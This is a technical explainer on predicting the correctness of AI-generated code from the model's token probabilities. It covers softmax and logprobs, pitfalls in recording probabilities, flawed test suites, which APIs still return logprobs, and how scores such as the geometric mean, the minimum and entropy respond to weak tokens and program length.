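# Predicting whether generated code is correct from the model's token probabilities

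## What token probabilities are and why they might predict correct code

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next. It writes a program one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model uses these probabilities to choose the next token and then normally discards them. But a program whose every token was probable might be more likely to work than one with several improbable tokens. If so, keeping the probabilities would provide an early warning of bad code with little extra computation.

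A model writes code one token at a time. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word, a bracket, an operator or a stretch of blank space, and the full list of tokens a model can write is its vocabulary. How the vocabulary divides code is partly an engineering choice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model, which inherited a vocabulary made for ordinary text. That vocabulary used more tokens than necessary for whitespace, so the researchers added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which let Codex represent code with about 30% fewer tokens. The number of token probabilities for the same program can therefore depend on the model that wrote it.

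### From logits to probabilities

At each step the network reads the prompt and every token written so far, and outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) describes how researchers extract the logits at each generation step and apply the softmax to them.

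Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens. It is writing a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range, and has just written `while low`.

| Next token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Probability if the first logit were 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| `<` | 2 | 7.39 | 0.260 | 0.117 |
| `!=` | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.016 |

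The last column shows how sensitive the function is. Adding 1 to the leading token's logit raises its probability from about 71% to about 87% and cuts the other two probabilities by more than half.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Which token the model writes depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here `<=`, so the same prompt should give the same program every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so `<` comes up about one time in four.

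Two settings commonly adjust the draw. Temperature is a constant that divides all the logits before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise `<=` to 0.88, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.55. By convention, temperature 0 means greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. At the 0.95 threshold Chen and colleagues used, `!=` would drop out because the other two tokens' probabilities add up to 0.965.

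Which method is better depends on how many attempts the user can make. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. Studies of confidence often use a single greedy program per problem. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) chose temperature 0, reasoning that busy developers typically look at only the first suggestion. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also uses one deterministic program per problem.

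The emitted-token probability is the probability of the token the model wrote. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so this is the largest probability at that position, but sampling can pick a less probable one. If it picks `<`, the emitted-token probability is 0.260, while the largest probability at that position is 0.705.

### Maximum softmax probability

That largest value is the maximum softmax probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using it to detect mistakes by classifiers, which are networks that pick one label from a fixed list. They ran trained classifiers on test examples and checked how well the maximum softmax probability alone separated right answers from wrong ones.

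The score separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 93% on CIFAR-10, which has colour images in ten classes, and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It was 82% for a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

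Taken at face value, though, the probabilities were misleading. Wrong answers still had an average probability of 86% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-100. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned the noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

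*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes the method as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat, at least for the related task of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

In one of their 2016 experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test error detection on a speech recogniser, which outputs a whole sequence of sounds. A transcript can be wrong by one sound or by twenty, so there was no clear line between right and wrong, a difficulty that matters for code.

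### When the output is a program

A 200-token program comes with 200 probabilities, one for each token, but no probability that the program is correct. Whether a token is correct also depends on the rest of the program. In the binary search, `while low < high` is the usual and correct loop if `high` starts at the length of the list, but if `high` starts at the last position, the loop needs `<=`, or it can stop before checking the last remaining item. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the term "token fragility" to describe how one flipped operator or misspelled function name can break an entire program, whereas readers can usually still understand a sentence with one wrong word.

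Correctness is a property of the whole program. Researchers can't judge it reliably by comparing the program with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that working and broken programs got similar scores on a standard measure of text overlap. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in real Python projects, and about half of the completions that passed all the tests differed from the original line.

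The usual standard is therefore functional correctness, which means that the program does what the task asked. In practice, the program must pass every test in a suite the model has not seen. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result, which gives the clear division between right and wrong that the speech transcripts lacked. HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems with such tests. They ran the generated programs in an isolated environment because untested code can do damage.

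### What passing the tests leaves open

A test suite checks only some inputs, so incorrect code can pass it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a HumanEval problem that asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. It still passed all the original tests. Liu and colleagues expanded the benchmark from fewer than ten tests per problem to about 764. Across 26 models, measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

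More recent test suites also let some incorrect solutions pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures the share of incorrect solutions that pass every test for a problem. This share averaged 8.27% over a sample of coding problems and fell to 2.11% with extra machine-generated tests.

Tests can also reject code that works. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its tasks, in which experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4%. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them,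 so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are also "flaky", so the same code can pass on one run and fail on the next. Spiess and colleagues found that 6.89% of the GPT-3.5 completions that matched the original line exactly still failed, because of network conditions, the order in which the tests ran and similar causes.

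Project maintainers may also reject code that passes fair tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often the same maintainers rejected human-written changes that had actually been accepted. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others were just badly written, which functional correctness is not meant to cover.

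Researchers judge confidence scores against test results, so faulty tests affect how accurate the scores appear. A high score looks wrong when a flawed test rejects a working program, and it looks right when a weak test suite passes a broken one.

### Likely text and working code

A token's probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next, given the text before it. This differs from the probability that the program works, so there would be a gap between the two even with perfect tests. According to *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), the problem is that the model assigns probabilities to tokens as it writes, while correctness depends on how the finished program behaves when it runs. The paper shows two CodeLlama solutions to the same task that have about the same average token probability. One correctly compares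 every pair of elements, while the other compares only neighbours and fails.

A model can be very good at estimating which token comes next and poor at estimating whether its code is correct. Spiess and colleagues found that the probability Codex gave a token closely matched how often that token came next. But its confidence did not match how often its code passed tests. Of the line completions they tested with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed.

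The original argument for a link between token probability and correctness predates large language models. If most published code works, code to which a model trained on published code assigns low probability should be wrong more often than usual. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested this on 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, using simple statistical models that predict a token from its neighbours and the rest of the file. Lines that programmers later fixed were less predictable than other lines. For the smallest fixes, the difference was 1.67 to 1.80 bits per token, which makes the typical token in a buggy line about a third as probable as one elsewhere. When the sample included larger fixes, the difference shrank to less than one bit. In one case, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the file otherwise used `trySuccess`, and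 the correction made the line far more predictable. In another, a programmer had reused a familiar line and forgotten to change the variable name, so the buggy line was highly predictable and the fix made it less so.

A later paper, *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), weakens the argument. It used bug collections that exclude unrelated edits and confirmed that buggy lines are often less predictable. But the corrected lines were on average just as unpredictable, and picking out buggy lines by this measure alone had a precision below 1%. One plausible explanation is that unusual code is harder to get right, and low probability reflects that difficulty more than the bug. It would still be of some use for scoring whole programs, since a hard problem is a good reason to check the answer. However, both studies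 scored existing code, whereas a language model under greedy decoding scores its own most likely choices, so slips like `setSuccess` should seldom appear in its output.

Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence of a link, though a weak one, in one model, a version of Codex. They had it write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. That program passed the tests on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. Using the tests to choose would have solved 77.5%, so choosing by probability achieved about a sixth of the possible gain.

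Token probabilities are attractive even as a weak signal because they already exist once the model has written its first program, and methods such as those in *Functional Entropy* (2026) compute a score directly from them. Tests have to be written by someone, and there usually aren't any in autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. Program analysis, which inspects code without running it, finds particular kinds of defect but, as Rathnasuriya and Yang point out, does not generally estimate whether an arbitrary program meets its specification. Other confidence methods have the model write many programs and measure how far they agree, or use a second model to judge the program. On Qwen3-14B, *Code Is More Than Text* reports that a score from a single greedy program, using only its five most uncertain positions, matched the best of the older many-sample methods with less than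 a third of the computation.

Such a score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination means that correct programs tend to score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the exact values. Calibration means that the scores are accurate as probabilities, so about 80% of programs that score 0.8 work.

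## Recording the right probability for each token

A score can fail at both discrimination and calibration because the software saved the wrong probability for each token. Several different probabilities could be recorded at every position. They often agree, and where they differ, the generated program looks the same whichever one was saved.

### The written token or the likeliest one

The maximum softmax probability and the emitted-token probability are equal under greedy decoding but can differ under sampling. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.3 and a third has 0.1. If the model samples the third, the maximum is still 0.6, but the emitted-token probability is 0.1.

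The maximum probability at a position shows only how strongly the model favored its top token. If two sampled programs are identical up to that position, and one continues with a token of probability 0.6 while the other continues with a token of probability 0.1, the maximum is 0.6 for both. The emitted token's probability distinguishes them, so it is the one to save for judging a particular program.

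It also has a clean mathematical meaning. For a prompt $x$ and a program of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability that the model writes exactly this program, when sampling without any adjustments, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it emitted. Multiplying the highest token probability at each step of a sampled program does not give the probability of any program. Once the model emits a token other than the most likely one, every later maximum depends on text that greedy decoding would not have produced.

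Papers use the names loosely. "MSP" can stand for maximum softmax probability or for maximum sequence probability, which usually means the product above. *Code Is More Than Text* has baselines called "Mean Probability" and "Max Probability", and "Max Probability" could mean the largest value at each position or the largest in the whole program. *Functional Entropy* is clearer because it defines some scores on the probability of the written token and others on a separate ranked list of the most likely tokens. Both papers score greedily decoded programs, where the written token is also the most likely one. The difference between the written token's probability and the largest probability matters when someone applies their formulas to sampled code.

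Software usually returns the natural logarithms of the probabilities, known as log probabilities or logprobs. A probability of 0.6 becomes −0.51 and 0.1 becomes −2.30, and raising $e$ to the logprob recovers the probability. Software uses logarithms because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to represent, and adding their logarithms instead avoids this problem.

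### Temperature and truncation

If the software saves the probabilities after temperature and top-p have changed them, the same model looks more or less confident depending on the settings.

| Token | No adjustment | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's adjusted probability approaches 1. Software that saves adjusted probabilities under greedy decoding will therefore record 1 for every token, and every program will get a perfect score.

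Truncation hides some of the model's uncertainty. In an example from the documentation of Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two. Rescaling those two to add up to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the first token appears more likely than not, although the model gave it a probability of only 0.3.

The remedy is to compute the probabilities from the original logits, at temperature 1 and without truncation, whatever settings were used to generate the code. *Code Is More Than Text* lists temperature 0 for generating the programs and temperature 1 for the entropy analysis. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running models, can return the logits before or after applying temperature and truncation, so the user has to request the original ones.

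With a hosted model, it is often unclear whether the returned logprobs have been adjusted for sampling settings such as temperature. One test is to send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the logprobs listed for the first output token. Only the prompt precedes that token, so unadjusted values should match apart from small numerical noise. A provider may also edit the values in other ways. One user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI computes its reported logprobs separately and hides information about special tokens, but gives no proof.

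### Scoring finished code in one pass

Anyone with access to the model's weights can also compute the probabilities afterwards. Once the program exists, the model no longer has to go token by token. It can read the prompt and the whole program together and produce the logits for all positions in one forward pass, meaning one run through the network. The logprob of each written token is then

$$\log p_t = z_{t,y_t} - \log \sum_j e^{z_{t,j}}$$

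where $z_{t,j}$ is the logit of vocabulary item $j$ as a candidate for position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token that the program has there.

It is easy to pair an output with the wrong token. The network's output after processing token 10 is its prediction for token 11, so the code must match each output to the next token. The prompt must also match the original exactly, including any hidden formatting the chat software added. Feeding in the saved token numbers is safer than feeding in the program's text, because the same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way.

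A program generated with greedy decoding provides a good check on the recorded probabilities. Almost every token should be the most likely one at its position, with rare exceptions where two candidates were nearly tied and rounding reversed their order.

For the 164 HumanEval problems, *Code Is More Than Text* reports 210 seconds to generate programs with Qwen3-14B and another 163 seconds for the extra pass that calculates entropy. Saving the written token's logprob during generation avoids most of this extra time, since the model has already computed the logits.

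A forward pass also works on code from another source, such as a person or a closed commercial model. The resulting probabilities come from the model running the pass, so they may still be a useful signal, but they don't measure the confidence of the model that wrote the code.

### Which models return log probabilities

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give full access to token probabilities. All five models in *Code Is More Than Text* are open-weight. Users of commercial models get only what the provider returns, and by late 2026 the two large providers that once offered logprobs had withdrawn them from many of their strongest models.

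OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked example for developers, describes one setting that returns the log probability of each output token and another that lists the most likely alternatives at each position. Restrictions on these settings came with reasoning models, which write intermediate text before the answer. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for 3 September states that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log probabilities nor custom temperature and top-p values. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells users of all GPT-6 models to remove these settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that these three can still return log probabilities when they answer without reasoning.

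Logprob support can vary between models from the same provider, so it is worth checking what each one returns. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four earlier OpenAI models. All four returned the emitted token's logprob. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when the user requested two or more. Scores that need the alternatives, such as entropy, are therefore ruled out for those three models, but a score that uses only the emitted tokens' probabilities would still work.

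Google withdrew logprobs from its newer Gemini models within about a year of introducing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests that had worked the day before now produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

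J_Kvt could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one user in the other thread reported that the 2.5 models had stopped returning them too. On 18 September, Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already been using them. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the logprobs setting, but a particular model may still reject it, so a short trial request is the safest way to check.

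Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini in July 2026. A user who can't set the temperature can't force greedy decoding, and so can't assume that the token the model wrote was the most likely one.

The restrictions don't reflect a technical limit of reasoning models. *Functional Entropy* computed token-probability scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, although the probabilities of the final code may not mean the same thing after a long stretch of reasoning. Because of the restrictions, the method is mainly available to people who run open-weight models or use hosted models that still return token probabilities. The restrictions also mean that published results for commercial models, such as those in *Functional Entropy* for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, come from models that are no longer the strongest.

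### Which tokens to count

A model's reply often contains more than the program, such as an introductory sentence, markers that open and close the code block, comments and an explanation. The program may also begin with import lines and a function header that the model copied from the prompt. Copied text tends to get probabilities close to 1, so it raises the average probability but provides little information about whether the rest of the program works.

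The simplest way to deal with text around the code is to keep the model from writing it. *Code Is More Than Text* supplied the start of the reply, including the marker that opens a Python code block, and had the model stop at the closing marker, so nearly everything the model wrote was part of the program.

The same paper tested whether to count the tokens in comments, which have no effect when the program runs. The test used Qwen3-14B and scored each program by top-5 entropy. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and top-5 entropy is the average over the five positions where it is highest. The figures below are averages over four sets of Python problems. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

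| Tokens counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.728 |
| Code only | 0.716 |
| Comments only | 0.375 |

When the researchers looked only at comments, choosing the program with the less uncertain comments was worse than guessing, because the correct program of a pair had the more uncertain ones in over 60% of cases. There are many good ways to phrase a comment, so uncertainty about the wording could well be uninformative. That would explain a figure near 50%, but it doesn't explain why the figure is this much higher.

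Even so, the score was 0.012 better with comments than without, and the paper advises keeping them. A difference that small, measured on a single model, seems too little to settle the matter. There is stronger evidence that code tokens alone provide almost all of the signal. Comments could do more harm with other models or prompts, because five uncertain words in one comment can fill all five places in a top-5 score.

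A stricter selection also drops much of the code. *TableMind++* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables by writing and running short programs. Its score covers only variable names, function names, numbers and text strings. They argue that keywords and assignment signs are so predictable that including them would hide doubt about the parts that matter ("probability dilution"). The score is the geometric mean of the selected tokens' probabilities, which for n tokens is the nth root of the product. If it falls below their threshold of 0.9, the model reviews and rewrites the code before running it.

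As a made-up example, suppose a line has 16 predictable tokens with probability 0.999 each and four names with probability 0.7 each. The geometric mean of all 20 probabilities is 0.93, which passes the threshold. The geometric mean for the names alone is 0.70, which fails, so the model has to look again.

When Cheng and colleagues removed this step, accuracy on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, fell from 45.48% to 43.60%, and accuracy on four other test sets fell by 0.27 to 1.19 percentage points. But that version had neither the rewriting nor the score, so the comparison doesn't show whether counting only the names works better than counting every token.

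The selection also leaves out operators. In the binary search from earlier, the only bug can be a `<` where the loop needs `<=`. A model could give the two operators nearly equal probabilities, and the score would not reflect it. For general code, the selection should include operators.

Since the evidence doesn't clearly favour one selection of tokens, it makes sense to save every token and label it as code, comment, copied text or formatting. The labels should use character positions, because one token can contain both the end of a statement and the start of the next line. Researchers can then compare selections on one set of problems and confirm the choice on another.

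### Mistakes and how they show

Mishandling missing values is probably the most dangerous mistake. If a script replaces them with zero, the score becomes perfect, because a logprob of 0 is a probability of 1. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and its documentation includes a sample GPT-5 reply whose logprobs field contains only `null`. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got an empty list after switching on structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed format.

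The recorded probability can also be far too low. OpenAI's API has used −9999 as a placeholder for the logprob of a generated token that isn't among the 20 most likely. One such value in a 200-token program lowers the average logprob by about 50, which brings the geometric mean of the token probabilities close to zero.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Saving temperature-adjusted values under greedy decoding | Every token has a probability of exactly 1 |
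| Saving values after top-p truncation | Many tokens have exactly 1, and alternatives have exactly 0 |
| Saving the maximum instead of the emitted-token probability when sampling | Two programs have the same value at the token where they first differ |
| Pairing each output with the wrong token | A greedy program has tiny probabilities almost everywhere |
| Changing the prompt or token boundaries when recomputing | Many tokens of a greedy program are not the likeliest at their position |
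| Treating missing values as zero | Programs without any data get a perfect score |
| Averaging in the −9999 stand-in | A few programs score practically zero because of one token |
| Counting text outside the program | The saved tokens, joined together, differ from the file that the tests ran |
| Scoring a program that hit the length limit | The last line breaks off, although the tokens before it look confident |

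## Combining token probabilities into one score, and the effect of length

Deciding whether to accept a program or check it requires a single score. Several formulas combine the saved token probabilities into one, and they can rank the same two programs differently. Most of the differences come from how much weight each formula gives to one improbable token and how the program's length affects the score.

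Two made-up programs, each 40 tokens long, illustrate the differences. In program A, 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.10. In program B, every token has a probability of 0.95.

### The product and the two means

The sequence probability is the product from the previous section. With $p_t$ as the emitted-token probability at position $t$ of a $T$-token program, it is

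$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The product is 0.068 for A and 0.129 for B. If both programs answered the same prompt, a model sampling without adjustments would write B about twice as often as A.

The product gets smaller with every token, so researchers usually take its $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean:

$$G = P^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

The second form is better to compute because it needs only the average of the saved logprobs. The geometric mean is 0.935 for A and 0.95 for B. A 40-token program in which every token had a probability of 0.935 would have the same product as A.

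The average logprob is the logarithm of the geometric mean $G$, and perplexity is $1/G$, so all three rank programs the same way once perplexity is reversed. Rathnasuriya and Yang list perplexity and "MSP" as separate metrics, but the two have identical AUROCs in all eight of their comparisons. Their MSP is probably the geometric mean, because the raw product of token probabilities would be very unlikely to match perplexity every time on programs of different lengths.

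The average token probability adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

It is 0.968 for A and 0.95 for B. So the average prefers A, while the product and the geometric mean prefer B.

The geometric mean can never be higher than the average. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 - pq = \left(\frac{p-q}{2}\right)^2 \geq 0$$

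The square of the average is therefore at least as large as the product, and taking square roots gives the result. With more than two tokens, the result holds because the logarithm flattens as it rises, so the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The two means are equal only when every token has the same probability, as in B. In A they differ by 0.033, entirely because of one token.

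### What one bad token does to each mean

Suppose the probability of one token halves. The product halves as well, so the geometric mean changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{1/T} = 2^{-1/T}$$

Halving one token's probability multiplies the geometric mean of the token probabilities by $2^{-1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For 40 tokens this is 0.983, a drop of 1.7%, whether the probability goes from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The arithmetic mean falls by $p_t/(2T)$, where $p_t$ is the token's original probability. Changing one token's probability can't move the arithmetic mean by more than $1/T$, or 0.025 for a 40-token program.

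The average therefore hardly distinguishes an unlikely token from a nearly impossible one. If the weak token in A had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10, the average would fall only from 0.968 to 0.965, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.935 to 0.833.

The general rule comes from the derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial p_t} = \frac{G}{T\,p_t} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \bar{p}}{\partial p_t} = \frac{1}{T}$$

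A small change in the probability of A's weak token changes the geometric mean about nine times as much as it changes the average. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometric mean as sensitive to small probabilities and the average as sensitive to large ones. The description of the average is slightly imprecise, because the average is equally sensitive to every token. However, most tokens in a program have high probabilities, so those make up most of the total.

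In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024) preferred the geometric mean because a product represents the probability of a sequence better than a sum does, and because the geometric mean was consistently better calibrated in their tests. They attributed the better calibration to its lower sensitivity to large token probabilities, which reduces the risk of overconfidence.

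However, Virk and colleagues scored English summaries of code, and they counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to the one a human developer had written. A summary with one odd word can still pass that test. Their calibration result is also partly expected from the arithmetic. If the raw scores are too high, a formula that can only give equal or lower values will tend to be closer to the true success rate, even if it is no better at ranking good outputs above bad ones.

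### Scores from the least confident tokens

Both means include every token, so they can suffer from the dilution that Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's data, the average token probability was 0.962 for the HumanEval+ programs that CodeLlama got right, while the least confident 10% of tokens averaged only 0.703. The other 90% must then have averaged about 0.99, the same as the easy tokens in program A.

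One alternative is to keep only the minimum token probability:

$$p_{\min} = \min_{t} \, p_t$$

This is 0.10 for A and 0.95 for B. Lin and colleagues argue for it in their study of code revision, where a model fixes a bug, closes a security hole or responds to a reviewer's comment. Most of the output is easy to predict, the real decisions are in a few edits, and one wrong token in an edit can invalidate the whole change.

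The minimum ignores every token except the least probable one, so a program with one token at 0.10 gets the same score as a program with twenty such tokens. The least probable token may also be harmless. Lin and colleagues point out that a correct token can have a low probability because several alternatives would have been equally correct, or because it is rare in the training data.

The lowest-k average is a compromise. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ positions with the lowest probabilities, then

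$$L_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in S_k} p_t$$

With $k = 5$, program A scores $(0.10 + 4 \times 0.99)/5 = 0.812$. Changing one of the five lowest token probabilities changes the score by a fifth as much, regardless of the program's length, and small changes to the other probabilities have no effect. With $k = 1$, the score is the minimum token probability.

Rathnasuriya and Yang set $k$ to a share of the program, using the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. In A, that is four tokens, and the score is 0.768. Lin and colleagues use the Kneedle algorithm to choose $k$ separately for each output. It sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest and looks for the "knee", the point where a steep rise turns into a plateau. In A, the plateau begins at the second token, so $k$ would be 2 and the score 0.545. In B, every probability is the same and there is no knee, so the method needs a rule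 for flat or nearly flat cases. Lin and colleagues take the ordinary average of the selected tokens' probabilities rather than the geometric mean, because the tokens can come from different parts of the output and don't form a sequence.

They also propose a version that tries to skip harmless tokens. It uses attention, the weights inside the network that determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The method selects the $k$ tokens with the highest values of

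$$w_t\,(1 - p_t)$$

where $w_t$ is one plus the total attention that token $t$ receives from its own position onwards. The score is the average probability of the selected tokens. An uncertain token that later code relies on, such as the name of a function, is more likely to make the selection than an uncertain token that nothing refers back to. The drawback is that it needs the network's internal weights, which hosted models don't normally return.

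A quantile is a single value from the sorted list of token probabilities, not an average. The 0.4 quantile is the value that 40% of the probabilities fall below, and the 0 quantile is the minimum. For program A, the 0 quantile is 0.10, but the 0.4 and 0.8 quantiles are both 0.99, so they don't reflect the weak token. They do drop for a program like B, in which the model was mildly unsure about most tokens.

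The formula also sets the scale of the score. Across Rathnasuriya and Yang's four models and three benchmarks, the average token probability for groups of correct or incorrect programs was between 0.88 and 0.96. The average of the lowest 10% of token probabilities was between 0.44 and 0.73. A threshold of 0.9 would pass most groups under the first formula and none under the second.

### Entropy and margin

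The scores so far use only the probability of the written token. Token entropy uses the whole list of possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

Here $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the binary search example, the three candidates after `while low` had probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. With natural logarithms, their entropy is 0.71, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

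Entropy measures uncertainty, so high entropy, unlike high probability, suggests that the code is wrong. Token entropies can be combined in the same ways as probabilities. The mean entropy averages over all positions, the maximum takes the most uncertain position, and top-K entropy extends the top-5 entropy from the previous section to any number of positions. *Code Is More Than Text* prefers top-K entropy to the maximum because one spike in entropy can be noise. The AUROC, averaged over the paper's models and benchmarks, improved steadily from K = 1 to K = 5 and then levelled off.

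*Functional Entropy* turns entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1, which it calls negentropy. It takes the K most likely tokens at a position, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, computes the entropy $H_t^{(K)}$ of the rescaled values, and then calculates

$$N_t = 1 - \frac{H_t^{(K)}}{\log K}$$

For the three candidates in the binary search, this gives 0.35. The program's score is the average or the minimum of these values over all positions. *Functional Entropy* uses K for the number of alternatives at one position, while *Code Is More Than Text* uses it for the number of positions that go into the average.

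The probability margin is simpler. It is the gap between the likeliest token and the runner-up, averaged over the program:

$$M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,1} - p_{t,2}\right)$$

For the binary search position alone, the gap is 0.705 − 0.260 = 0.445.

Entropy can distinguish between positions where the emitted token has the same probability. Suppose that probability is 0.5 at two positions. At the first, one other token has the remaining 0.5. At the second, fifty other tokens have 0.01 each. The entropies are 0.69 and 2.65. It is unclear which position should cause more concern, because the first could be a choice between `<` and `<=`, where one option is a bug, and the second could be the name of a new variable, where any option would work.

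Entropy also depends on how many alternative tokens the model returns, and some hosted models return at most five. Keeping only the top five tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 lowers the entropy of the second position from 2.65 to 0.37. The first position stays at 0.69, so it now has the higher entropy. Entropy over the full vocabulary and entropy over a short list of alternatives are therefore different scores, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

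### What happens when programs get longer

If both programs grow to 400 tokens, A still has one token with probability 0.10, and its other 399 are at 0.99. All 400 of B's tokens are at 0.95.

| Score | A, 40 tokens | B, 40 tokens | A, 400 tokens | B, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.068 | 0.129 | 0.0018 | 0.0000000012 |
| Geometric mean | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.984 | 0.950 |
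| Average | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Lowest-5 average | 0.812 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.950 |
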